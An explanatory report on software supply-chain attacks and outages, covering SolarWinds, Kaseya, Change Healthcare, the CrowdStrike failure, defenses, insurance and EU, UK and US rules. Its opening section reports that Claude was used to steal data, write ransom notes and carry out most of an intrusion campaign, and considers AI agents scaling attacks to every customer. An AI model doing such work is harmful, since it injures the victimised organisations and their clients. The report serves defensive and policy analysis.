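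### Would AI agents let attackers pursue every customer?

If the SolarWinds attackers pursued only 100 customers because they had too few people to pursue more, AI agents could let the next group pursue all 18,000. Two reports that Anthropic published in 2025 support this. One, from August, described a criminal who used the company's Claude Code tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations. Claude helped decide which data to take, estimate how much each victim could pay and write the ransom notes. REvil lacked the people for this kind of work in 2021.

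In November Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude against about 30 organizations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. But Anthropic also reported that the group succeeded in only a small number of cases, and that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

With AI doing 80% to 90% of the work, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many victims. The SolarWinds attackers could have pursued 500 to 1,000 victims instead of 100, which is still less than 6% of the 18,000 customers that downloaded the update. To pursue all 18,000 with the same staff, they would have needed AI to do about 99.4% of the work. The best models have improved greatly since those reports, so the share that AI can do is probably higher now. However, investigators still report AI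 in only a small share of incidents, and there seems to be no well-documented case of AI agents working through all the customers of a hijacked supplier.

Attackers could already automate simple thefts, so labor did not limit them. The Drift attackers exported records from hundreds of companies with ordinary scripts, and Shai-Hulud spread by itself. The work that takes judgment comes afterwards, when someone has to read the stolen data, pick out the useful passwords and try them on other systems. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told the senators in 2021 that state hackers stored and indexed what they collected so they could return to it later. AI agents could search such collections for every victim, including small firms that no person would have bothered to examine.

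How much AI helps attackers who take over a supplier depends on what they want. A ransomware gang reveals itself to each victim, so it loses little secrecy by attacking everyone at once. AI could also do much of its negotiating. Its main remaining limit is time, since a supplier like Kaseya may cut off access within an hour. Spies still risk discovery even if their labor costs nothing, because every additional victim can expose them. To stay hidden, an agent that breaks into 18,000 networks would have to be far less noticeable in each than the SolarWinds attackers were.

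AI can also make discovery more likely. In 2020 a customer had little reason to analyze a million lines of code from a trusted supplier, and FireEye did so only as a last resort. A security company could now have models check every important update for code that doesn't belong. If this doubled p, the spies' expected victim-months would halve, however many victims they chose.

### What the defenses would have stopped

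Each of the usual safeguards protects a different step between the programmer and the customer, so no single one would have stopped all of these attacks.

| | SolarWinds | Kaseya | Drift | Shai-Hulud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | No | No | No | No |
| Comparing separate builds | Yes | No | No | Yes, if someone checks |
| Limiting suppliers' access | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
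| Separate approval of releases | No | No | No | Yes |

#### Signed and reproducible builds

Signing stops an outsider from sending customers a fake update or altering a real one on the way. It did not help Orion's customers, because SolarWinds signed the altered versions itself. REvil used VSA's normal functions, and the Drift attackers sent no update.

A reproducible build produces exactly the same file every time someone builds the same source code. If two organizations build a product separately and their files differ, something has interfered with one of the builds. Comparing builds would have exposed the Orion attack, because a clean server would have built the same source code into a file without the backdoor. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different login credentials and compares the results.

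The protection depends on the three environments not failing together. If attackers have an independent 1% chance of controlling each one, their chance of controlling all three is one in a million. But if one administrator's account gives access to all three, they are about as likely to control all three as they are to steal that account. The same kind of correlation reduces the benefit of having several suppliers.

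Comparing builds also fails if the attackers change the source code, because every build then contains the same malicious code. Shai-Hulud instead added its code to the published packages, so anyone who had rebuilt them from the public source would have noticed a difference, but few users of free packages do this.

#### Limited access

Customers can limit what a supplier's program or password can reach. An Orion server has to communicate with the network it monitors but rarely needs to contact unknown internet addresses. SolarWinds found that the backdoor could do nothing on servers without internet access, so a customer who allowed only necessary connections would probably have been safe.

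At the Senate hearing, Ron Wyden asked the witnesses whether such advice, which the NSA and NIST already gave, offered real protection. SolarWinds' chief executive said it did, Kurtz said that firewalls helped but were not enough, and Smith and Mandia said it depended. Mandia said that FireEye ran more than 600 simulated attacks a year and that a firewall had never stopped one. That is a good argument against relying on a firewall alone, but the Orion backdoor differed from a simulated attacker, who can look for another way through, because it had to contact its makers before they could use it.

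Kaseya's case is harder because a management tool needs wide powers to be useful. A service provider could have let only known IP addresses reach its VSA server, which would have kept most outsiders from exploiting the flaws. Drift's customers could have given the tool access to fewer records, and tokens that expired after a few hours would have given thieves less time. These measures reduce what someone who steals a supplier's access can do, though they don't remove that access.

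#### Separate approval

A supplier can require a second person to approve each release. This would have stopped Shai-Hulud from spreading automatically, because a stolen token alone could not have published a new version. After the attack, GitHub, which owns npm, announced plans to require a second login step for publishing from a programmer's computer and to limit publishing tokens to seven days.

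The approval has to use something that the thief does not also have. In the LiteLLM case, Arghire reports, the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Automated release systems can have a similar weakness. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes attackers who abused the project's own release process, so the malicious versions came from the genuine publisher. A physical security key that a maintainer has to touch for each release is much harder to steal remotely, but it gives little protection if the maintainer approves releases without checking them.

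Approval would not have helped SolarWinds, because a second person reviewing Orion's source code would have approved a clean copy.

#### Waiting before installing

Customers can also protect themselves by waiting to install new versions. Security companies often find poisoned open-source packages within hours or days, so a programmer who installs only versions at least a week old avoids many of them. Waiting a week would not have protected Orion customers, because the backdoor stayed hidden for almost nine months.

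Waiting also delays fixes. Customers lose little by waiting a week for a version that only adds features, but if attackers are already using a flaw, leaving it unpatched is usually much riskier than installing a release that might be hijacked.

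## Substitutes, fallbacks and who pays

The failure of a shared supplier hurts a customer for as long as the customer has no other way to do the same job. Suppose the job is worth L a day, staff can do a share m of it by hand, the supplier takes T days to recover and moving to another supplier takes S days. The customer then loses about

loss = L × (1 − m) × min(T, S)

If a supplier is down for 60 days and the work that depends on it is worth $100,000 a day, a customer with no alternative loses $6 million. One that can do 30% of the work by hand loses $4.2 million, and one that can also switch suppliers in 14 days loses $980,000. Switching doesn't help in a one-day outage like the Microsoft 365 failure of 12–13 November 2026, because the supplier recovers first. Only manual work or a second supplier that is already running helps in an outage that short.

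### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, runs a clearinghouse, which passes claims from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to insurers and helps return payments. It processed one in three US healthcare claims, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial losses for hospitals stemming from Change attack*. UnitedHealth put its share of all payments lower, at about 6%.

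*Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), given to the Senate Finance Committee by UnitedHealth's chief executive, describes the attack. On 12 February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a Change remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They moved through the network, copied data and, on 21 February, encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth did not yet know how they had got in, so it disconnected Change's data centers. This kept the attack from spreading to customers but stopped the service for everyone.

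By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. UnitedHealth restored the electronic payments platform on 15 March, more than three weeks after the attack, but insurers and providers still had to reconnect to it. On 1 May, ten weeks after the attack, medical claims were flowing at nearly normal levels, partly because providers had found other ways to submit them. Change's own payment processing was at 86% of its earlier volume.

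The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals between 9 and 12 March and found that 94% had suffered financially and 74% saw effects on patient care (AHA, 2024). More than 80% said the attack had hurt their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those were losing at least $1 million a day in revenue. Almost 40% reported delays in meeting insurers' requirements, such as approval before a treatment (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2024).

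Most hospitals found workarounds, such as typing in claims by hand, but 81% of them called these only somewhat successful, Fierce Healthcare reported. In the same article, Kodiak Solutions, whose billing software serves more than 1,850 hospitals, found that the number of claims sent to insurers had fallen by a third and their value by 63%. If both figures cover the same claims, the average claim that got through was worth about 45% less than before, so expensive claims were held up more often.

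#### Why nobody could simply switch

Change had competitors, and UnitedHealth itself sent traffic to them. But a clearinghouse has to connect a hospital to its insurers, so a hospital that switches must link its billing software to the new clearinghouse and register with each insurer through it. Two-thirds of the surveyed hospitals called switching difficult or very difficult, and thousands of providers were attempting it in the same weeks. AHA told the senators that the outage also hampered most insurers.

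Poor information made it harder for hospitals to decide whether to switch suppliers. According to the hospitals' association, UnitedHealth at first said little and played down the effect on claims. A hospital that expects its supplier back in three days has no reason to start a switch that takes three weeks. If it learns on day 20 that the outage will last 60 days, it has lost 20 days it could have spent switching.

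Cash reserves were therefore an important fallback. A hospital that loses 60% of its income can pay its staff for 50 days if its reserves equal 30 days of spending, but for only about 17 days if they equal ten. The American Hospital Association (AHA) likewise found that the harm varied with a hospital's cash, its reliance on Change and whether it had other suppliers.

#### The cost

UnitedHealth paid the attackers $22 million, according to Southwick's *Senators grill UnitedHealth CEO on Change Healthcare cyberattack* (2024). In May 2024 the company expected the attack to reduce that year's profit by up to $1.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* (2024). UnitedHealth later estimated that the full cost for 2024 was about $3.1 billion and that the attackers took the data of about 190 million people.

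Those sums leave out what hospitals and clinics spent on extra staff time and borrowing. By 26 April UnitedHealth, whose failure had stopped their income, had advanced them more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans. Witty admitted that some early offers were too small because UnitedHealth could not see how many claims each provider normally sent.

### Four ways to depend less on one supplier

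| | Cost | Helps most with | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers in parallel | High all the time | Any outage at one supplier | They share a component or a login |
| Standby supplier | Idle capacity and rehearsals | Outages longer than the switch | It relies on the same connection, or has copied damaged data |
| Manual procedures | Low until needed, then a lot of labor | Short outages and urgent work | Staff need records from the failed system |
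| Portable data | Regular exports and test imports | Long outages, or a supplier that closes | The copy is stored with the failed supplier |

#### In parallel

Form3 processes payments for large UK banks. InfoQ's *How to Run on Three Clouds at Once, and When Not to* (2026) reports on a talk by two Form3 engineers, Kevin Holditch and Ross McFarlane. In 2021 the UK's banking regulator worried that too many banks depended on one cloud provider, and one of Form3's largest customers then demanded that Form3 use several. Form3 had built its system on services that only Amazon offers, because that was the fastest way for a small team to start. It had to replace those parts with software that runs anywhere, and its system now runs on Amazon, Google and Microsoft at once.

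The database keeps copies of the records in all three clouds and accepts a change once a majority of the copies have recorded it. If one cloud fails, the other two still hold a majority of the copies. With only two clouds, losing the one that holds most of the copies would stop all payments, so a third cloud, or at least a small third site, matters. When Google's cloud had a major outage in summer 2025, payments continued through the other two, and Holditch found only a low-priority alert.

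But one database and one messaging system span all three clouds. If each cloud is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, and the outages are independent, two particular clouds are down together for about 32 seconds a year. A shared database that is down 0.01% of the time adds 53 minutes, which is almost all of the remaining risk. A flaw in the database, or a Linux flaw like Copy Fail, could also expose the records in every cloud. Form3's design protects it well from a provider's outage but much less from an attack on software it runs in all three clouds.

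The design is also expensive. Form3's engineers had to write their own tools to keep maintenance in one cloud from disturbing the others. According to QCon London, the conference where they spoke, the work took years and included several dead ends. Holditch advised companies without the budget or a strong technical team not to try it, because the cost could bankrupt them.

Running two suppliers' products on the same computer can make failures more likely. If two security products both run in the Windows kernel, a fault in either one can crash the machine. To protect itself from another failure like CrowdStrike's, a company would have to install one product on half of its computers and the other on the rest, and be able to operate with only one half working.

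#### On standby

Form3 chose a cheaper design in the United States. American customers wanted a main site in the east and a reserve site in the west, and a database that needed consensus between sites across the continent would have been too slow. Form3 ran the service on Amazon's cloud in the east and kept backups ready to restore on Google's cloud in the west.

Two weeks after the launch, an Amazon outage cut Form3's connection to the payment network. The team debated switching to the reserve and decided to wait, which turned out to be right. Switching means restoring a backup, which takes time and loses any data added since the last copy. For example, if an outage costs $100,000 an hour, restoring takes four hours and sorting out the missing payments costs $200,000, switching is worthwhile only if the team expects the outage to last more than six hours, and nobody knows at the start how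 long it will last. Form3 is now copying data to the reserve continuously, which shortens the restore and reduces the data lost. It is also building a way for individual customers to rehearse the switch.

EU clearing houses face a similar choice. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and pays if one of them defaults, so an outage at a clearing house can stop markets. Dmitrij Senko, a senior risk manager, said that the German regulator BaFin had made clear that a single cloud was not sufficient, and that firms needed two clouds or a fallback on their own premises (Alexander, 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*). Klaus Löber, who chairs the committee that supervises clearing houses at the EU's securities regulator, warned in May that such dependencies are hard to replace and even harder to unwind under stress. He added that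 new technology brings "no automatic resilience dividend" (Löber, 2026, *Keynote speech*). For example, a clearing house that has never moved its live service to its second cloud does not know whether that fallback works.

#### By hand, and with a copy of the data

Manual work shares no software with the failed supplier, so it is the only one of the four that a common flaw can't directly affect. But it is limited by volume. If a clinic's staff can type in 15% of its usual claims, a 60-day outage leaves 51 days' worth to work through afterwards. Manual work also depends on records. Nurses can write on paper for a day, but they need to know which drugs each patient takes, so a hospital should print that list or store it elsewhere before an outage.

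A portable copy of the data shortens S, the time to switch, because the new supplier can load it instead of starting from nothing. It doesn't help in the first hours. It also gives thieves one more copy to steal, and attackers who encrypt a company's main files will look for its backups. A fallback can also fail along with the system it is meant to restore, as happened in July 2024 when recovery keys were stored on servers that had crashed.

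### What suppliers pay

Software contracts usually limit what a supplier owes if its product fails, often to roughly what the customer paid. A lawyer told ASIS, an association of security professionals, that most security companies' contracts exclude or cap losses like those of July 2024.

Delta Air Lines is testing a limit on supplier liability in court. It says the CrowdStrike outage cost it $550 million, less about $50 million in fuel saved by canceling flights, according to Gizmodo. CrowdStrike's lawyers put its liability below $10 million, Fortune (2024) reported, or less than 2% of the net loss Delta claims.

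Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. In May 2025 a judge dismissed part of the case but let Delta try to prove gross negligence, a failure to take even slight care. The judge pointed to Delta's argument that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error (KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*). The ruling matters because courts often refuse to apply a contract's limit on liability to gross negligence. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, the judge also allowed a claim for computer trespass, based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike changed its machines without consent. If that claim succeeds, it could affect every supplier that updates its customers' software remotely.

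In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence. Courts have mostly ruled in its favor in other cases. On 20 May 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by airline passengers, and courts have also dismissed shareholders' suits. Passengers may still pursue some claims against Delta itself, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

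#### Why a cap weakens the incentive to test

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, from its annual report, lists outage expenses of $60.1 million and $117.7 million in two fiscal years, after insurance. Another $18.1 million in the next quarter brought the total to about $196 million, or 3.6% of Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate of the largest US companies' losses. The total excludes lost sales and the free products and other concessions that CrowdStrike gave customers.

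Suppose extra testing costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of such a failure by one percentage point. Customers save an average of $54 million a year, but the supplier saves only about $2 million, so it loses $8 million. The testing would pay for itself only if a failure cost the supplier at least $1 billion, including lost customers and damage to its reputation. A large company with rivals may well expect to lose that much, but one whose customers can't leave can expect to lose less. Customers' ability to switch therefore gives the supplier some of the incentive to test that liability would.

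Making suppliers pay for all losses has drawbacks too. Few could pay $5.4 billion, prices would rise, and the volunteers behind open-source components would have good reason to stop. Customers would also have less reason to prepare, and preparation matters a great deal. United Airlines was fully back by the morning of 22 July 2024, with one flight canceled that day, while Delta canceled flights for five days after the same faulty update. The US government investigated Delta's slower recovery and closed the inquiry in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

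### What insurers pay

Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves, and their policy limits are low compared with the cost of a long outage.

Under United's policy, for example, the airline absorbs the first $50 million, and the main insurer then pays up to $15 million before other insurers' layers begin. In July 2026, two years after the outage, one of the insurers, Homesite, asked a court to rule that it owed nothing. *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) reports the insurer's allegation that United counted money it had already recovered from others toward the $50 million. United and Homesite also disagree about travel vouchers, which United says the law required and Homesite calls voluntary. A policy that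 pays after years of dispute does little for a company that needs cash during the outage.

#### Many claims from one cause

Insurance works best when claims are independent. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the worst year in 200 costs only about $125 million. If all the claims come from one shared supplier that has a 1% chance a year of failing, the average is still $100 million, but the worst year in 200 costs $10 billion. This is the correlated loss from the monoculture argument, and the insurer has to hold enough money to survive it.

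To estimate such a loss, an insurer:

1. works out which policyholders depend on which suppliers
2. describes a failure, with its probability, its length and the share of customers it reaches
3. applies each policy's waiting period, the part the customer bears and the limit
4. repeats this for thousands of simulated years and looks at the worst ones

The first step is the weakest. Insurers can ask a company which cloud it uses, but few companies know every component inside their products. A list of MOVEit's customers would not have included British Airways.

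*Counting the cost*, a 2017 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modeling company Cyence, estimates losses from a flaw in every version of an operating system with 45% of the world market. In its scenario, an analyst on a train leaves behind a paper report that describes the flaw, and criminals who buy the report build exploits and attack businesses for money. The average estimated loss was $9.7 billion for a large event and $28.7 billion for an extreme one, of which insurers would have paid about 8% and 7% respectively. Those shares are probably out of date because more companies now have cyber insurance. The assumption that criminals need someone to lose a report is more dated, since they can use current AI models to look for the flaw themselves. This makes the scenario more likely but doesn't make any single event larger.

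A small rise in the chance of a shared failure can change cover more abruptly than prices. Suppose an insurer holds enough money for the worst year in 200, which has a probability of 0.5%. If it thinks a shared failure has a 0.4% chance, it doesn't have to hold money for that failure. If AI raises the chance to 0.6%, average claims from this cause rise by half, but the money the insurer must hold jumps by billions. It may then prefer to lower its limits for shared failures, which leaves customers with the part of the loss they can least afford.

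Cover under some policies also depends on how quickly the customer installs fixes. Years before the surge of 2026, the insurer Chubb introduced a clause that reduces cover in steps once a customer has left a published flaw unfixed for more than 45 days. Rapid7 found that attackers now exploit severe flaws within three days on average, so most of the danger comes while the customer still has full cover. Shortening the period to match would protect the insurer, but customers who need weeks to test an update would lose cover just when they need it.

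### Would small customers be safer on their own?

A small customer may still be better off with a large supplier. Suppose a clinic that runs its own records system has a 5% chance each year of an attack that shuts the system down for 20 days. With a large supplier, the chance is 1%, but the outage lasts 60 days because all the supplier's customers need help at once. The clinic would lose an average of one day a year on its own and 0.6 days with the supplier. If it can use paper records for the first 30 days of an outage, it would lose nothing on its own and an average of 0.3 days a year with the supplier. The better choice depends on how likely and how long the outages are, and on how long the clinic can manage without its computers.

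There is some evidence that small customers are safer with hosted services. The Kaseya attack of 2021 and the SharePoint attacks of 2025 hit customers' own servers and apparently spared the hosted versions. At-Bay, a cyber insurer, has reported that clients who ran their own remote-access gateways were several times as likely to suffer ransomware as those who used a hosted one or none. But At-Bay sells security services, and companies that run their own gateways may differ in other ways, for example by having older systems. These cases also concern attacks on customers' own machines, so they leave out the rarer disasters at the supplier.

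The Change Healthcare attack is evidence for both sides of the argument over concentration. UnitedHealth says it repels more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year, yet the attackers got in through a portal that lacked a protection a small clinic could have switched on in an afternoon. Afterward, experts from Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon worked with security specialists to rebuild Change's systems in weeks, a job Witty said would normally have taken many months. Witty had every reason to present the recovery favorably, but a clinic with a wrecked server could not have called on the same people.

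## What the rules ask of suppliers and their customers

Contracts and insurance leave customers with most of the cost when a shared supplier fails. Lawmakers have responded by requiring customers to examine their suppliers, putting some suppliers under direct supervision, and requiring software makers to report and fix flaws. The most detailed rules are for finance, where one bank's failure to make payments quickly causes problems for other banks.

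### Registers and concentration checks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to roughly 19,000 banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology services. If a bank relies on a payment processor for a critical function, and the processor relies on a cloud company, the bank's register should show both.

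The register lists contracts, so it misses software that comes without one, such as Log4j or libwebp. DORA's technical standards separately require firms to track the open-source libraries in services that support their critical functions, but a bank can seldom look inside a supplier's product. Liber (2026) points out in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain* that customers of hosted services can often see little of their providers' security controls and dependencies, which makes the required assessments hard to do well.

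Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm must assess concentration risk, including whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already buys other important services from the same supplier or a connected one. It must then weigh alternatives, such as using several suppliers, and have a plan for leaving. The firm may still sign after doing this, and the lawmakers wrote in DORA's preamble that strict caps on a firm's dependence on its suppliers were not appropriate.

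This assessment covers one firm's dependence, but a sector can be concentrated even if every firm in it has spread its risk. Suppose 100 banks each run half of their work on Amazon's cloud and half on Microsoft's. Each bank can show its supervisor that it has two suppliers, but a failure at Amazon disrupts all 100. If 50 banks used only Amazon and 50 used only Microsoft, each bank would look more concentrated, but the same failure would disrupt only 50. The first arrangement is better only if a bank can keep operating with half of its systems.

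The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on banks' suppliers in June 2023. It covers the relationship from planning and vetting to ending the contract, and advises banks to put the most effort into the riskiest suppliers. Unlike DORA, it does not have the force of law. It encourages banks to keep a list of their suppliers but sets no common format, so US regulators can't simply combine the lists to count how many firms depend on one company, as European supervisors can with thousands of registers.

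The two systems also set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Under DORA, a firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one within about a month. US banks have 36 hours to notify their regulator of a serious incident, and their service companies must tell the banks as soon as possible about a disruption lasting four hours or more.

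### Europe's critical suppliers

DORA also lets the EU's three financial authorities, for banking (EBA), securities (ESMA) and insurance (EIOPA), supervise some suppliers directly. They choose these critical third parties by four criteria:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of its customers and the assets they hold
- how important those customers are to the financial system
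- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard the supplier would be to replace

The European Supervisory Authorities began with data from firms' registers when deciding which technology suppliers to designate as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On 18 November 2025 they published a list of 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes a mix of large cloud providers, data center operators, network companies and makers of financial technology. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom are among them. The list does not include CrowdStrike, whose faulty update disrupted many banks in 2024, or any open-source project.

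Each company on the list has a Lead Overseer from one of the three authorities (RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*). The overseer can demand documents, investigate and inspect premises. If the company does not cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €300 billion would pay up to about €8 million a day, or roughly €1.5 billion in total, which is about half a percent of its annual turnover.

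The overseer can also recommend changes, including measures against single points of failure, and DORA specifically mentions how the supplier rolls out patches and updates. A supplier that rejects a recommendation does not have to pay the daily penalty, which applies to refusing information or an investigation. But it must say within 60 days whether it will comply or explain why not, and the overseer can publicize a refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts.

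That last resort is hardest to use against the most important suppliers. A supplier gets on the list partly because its customers can't easily replace it, so an order to stop using it would hurt the banks before the supplier. A supplier that knows this has less reason to fear the order. Publicity and the wish to keep regulated customers probably influence it more.

The overseers' powers are also limited because they need a supplier's consent to inspect premises outside the EU. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. If engineers in Seattle make a faulty change, an inspector in Dublin or Luxembourg may learn about it only from the documents the company provides.

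### Britain's named services

The UK's rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no one for 18 months, because the Treasury had not named any suppliers. The Treasury decides which companies to name, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee the companies it names.

The first four suppliers to come under oversight, on 13 July 2026, were the European or British companies through which Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle sell cloud services. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organizations rely on these four providers, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical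 third parties* (Wraight, 2026). The government expects the total to stay small.

Customers of Form3, the payments company that runs on three clouds at once, now depend less on any single cloud and more on Form3. With its decision, the Treasury recognized that a company that spreads risk for many banks can itself become a shared supplier.

Oversight covers only the specific services that suppliers provide to the financial sector. This keeps regulators out of matters that don't concern banks, but attackers can come in through the rest of a supplier's business. If the same login system controls a supplier's payment platform and its office software, a flaw in the office software may let attackers into the payment platform. The rules partly address this by requiring suppliers to map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each service. Suppliers must also control changes to the service,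 test how they would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to regulators and customers.

The regulators are still deciding who pays for their work. Until 19 January 2027 they are collecting views on which principles to follow, what to base the fees on and how to calculate them, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). They have asked for income figures from the named suppliers and from others that expect to be named. In an earlier consultation, suppliers mostly wanted to limit their costs, while financial firms wanted more information from suppliers and more accountability.

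### American examinations

US regulators got a similar power much earlier. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can examine a company that performs services for a bank as if the bank did the work itself. They share the results with the banks that use the service but don't publish them. Banks must notify their regulator when they hire such a company.

US regulators can examine a supplier whether or not it is on a list of the largest. That includes a company that keeps the accounts of 50 small-town banks, which would hardly count as critical to the whole financial system under DORA's criteria but may be the most dangerous supplier those banks have. The weakness of the American approach is that outsiders can't see which suppliers regulators have examined or what they found, so a hospital or an airline with the same supplier learns nothing from the examination.

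An examiner can also do more about a hosted service than about a program that banks install themselves, where the banks are often responsible for the delay. The European and British lists are also weighted toward hosted services. Yet exposure windows are longest in customer-installed software and its components.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers this other software. It applies to companies that sell hardware or software in the EU, whoever the customers are. It covers hosted services only if a product needs them to work, as when a door lock depends on its maker's servers. A separate EU directive, NIS2, covers most other cloud services.

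#### Reporting within a day

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers have exploited a flaw in its product must report it to the national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that ENISA runs.

| Deadline | What the manufacturer sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the attack | An early warning |
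| 72 hours after learning of the attack | General information about the flaw, the exploit and any protection available |
| 14 days after a fix or other protection is available | A final report |

In October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter that governments would build up a database of unfixed flaws. Spies and criminals would want to steal it, they argued, and the governments themselves might use it for surveillance.

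Google's researchers counted about 11 zero-days a month in 2026. If manufacturers reported all of them and took 20 days to fix each one, the platform would hold only about seven unfixed flaws at a time, whereas Anthropic's backlog of reported open-source flaws runs to thousands. The early reports need to contain only general information, so someone who stole them would not necessarily get a working exploit. The final text also lets a national team delay passing a report on to other countries if the flaw is too sensitive.

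The objection still has some force, because the flaws reported on the platform are known to be exploitable. A thief who learns a product's name and the general nature of its flaw could point an AI model at the right part of the code and might have an exploit in hours. A 24-hour warning therefore needs more careful protection than it did in 2023, even if it contains no technical details. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies file incident reports under DORA and several other laws through one entry point, also run by ENISA. This would make that system a more attractive target.

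#### Fixes from December 2027

The rest of the Act applies from December 2027, as *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) notes. That report is from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. From that date, manufacturers will have to fix flaws "without delay" and supply the fixes free of charge, normally for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must separate security fixes from new features, so customers can install an urgent fix without accepting other changes. Where it suits the product, they must also turn on automatic security updates by default and let users opt out.

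The Act therefore pushes customer-installed software toward remote updates by the supplier. Small firms should get patches sooner, but they will also get defective updates sooner. The Act sets no rules on how large the first group in a staged rollout should be or how long to wait before updating the next group.

Volunteers who publish free code outside a business are exempt. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties, mainly to have a security policy and cooperate with authorities. Authorities can't fine them. A manufacturer that puts an open-source component into its product has the main responsibility. If it finds a flaw in the component, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written. Those fixes could ease volunteer maintainers' backlog of reports.

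Manufacturers must also list the components in their products, but the list only has to cover the top level, meaning the components the manufacturer itself chose. Log4j was often five levels down, so a manufacturer that listed only what the law requires could still have missed it in December 2021.

### Patching deadlines for US agencies

The US government's rules for its own computers come closest to setting a patching speed. In 2021 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw in its catalog of exploited flaws by a set date. The default deadline was two weeks for flaws given an ID number in 2021 or later, and CISA can shorten it. Agencies had nine days from the public announcement to fix the React flaw of December 2025. The order does not bind the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or private companies, although many companies use the catalog to decide what to fix first.

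A two-week deadline is slow compared with attackers but fast compared with most customers. If an agency fixes its systems at an even pace over the 14 days, the average system stays vulnerable for seven days after CISA lists the flaw. In the earlier exposure model, where half of the remaining systems were fixed every 30 days, the average was 43 days.

The clock, however, starts only when CISA learns of an attack. A 2019 directive set deadlines by severity for agencies' internet-facing systems: 15 days for critical flaws and 30 days for those rated high. This approach starts the clock sooner but gives agencies far more flaws to fix, most of which attackers never use.

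### The rules against a flaw found by AI

| Rule | Who must act | Time allowed for a fix | Open-source components | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, customers' duties | Financial firms | Each firm sets its own | Firms track those behind critical functions | Firms assess it, with no cap |
| DORA, oversight | 19 suppliers | None, but overseers can recommend changes | Only inside the suppliers' services | Overseers can recommend measures |
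| UK regime | Nine suppliers | None | Only inside the named services | No cap |
| US bank supervision | Banks and their service companies | None | Only through general checks | No cap |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | "Without delay" from December 2027 | Yes, through the product maker | Not covered |
| CISA's 2021 directive | Federal civilian agencies | Two weeks by default | Yes, if CISA lists the flaw | Not covered |

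Java4Shell would have triggered almost none of these duties in its first ten days. There was no confirmed attack to trigger the European reporting duty, and no entry in CISA's catalog to start the 2021 directive's deadline. An agency that met every federal deadline could still have left the flaw open. Waiting for evidence of attacks made sense when weeks passed between a fix and the first exploit, because the catalog kept agencies from wasting effort. Attackers now exploit severe flaws in three days on average, so the deadline may start after much of the damage is done.

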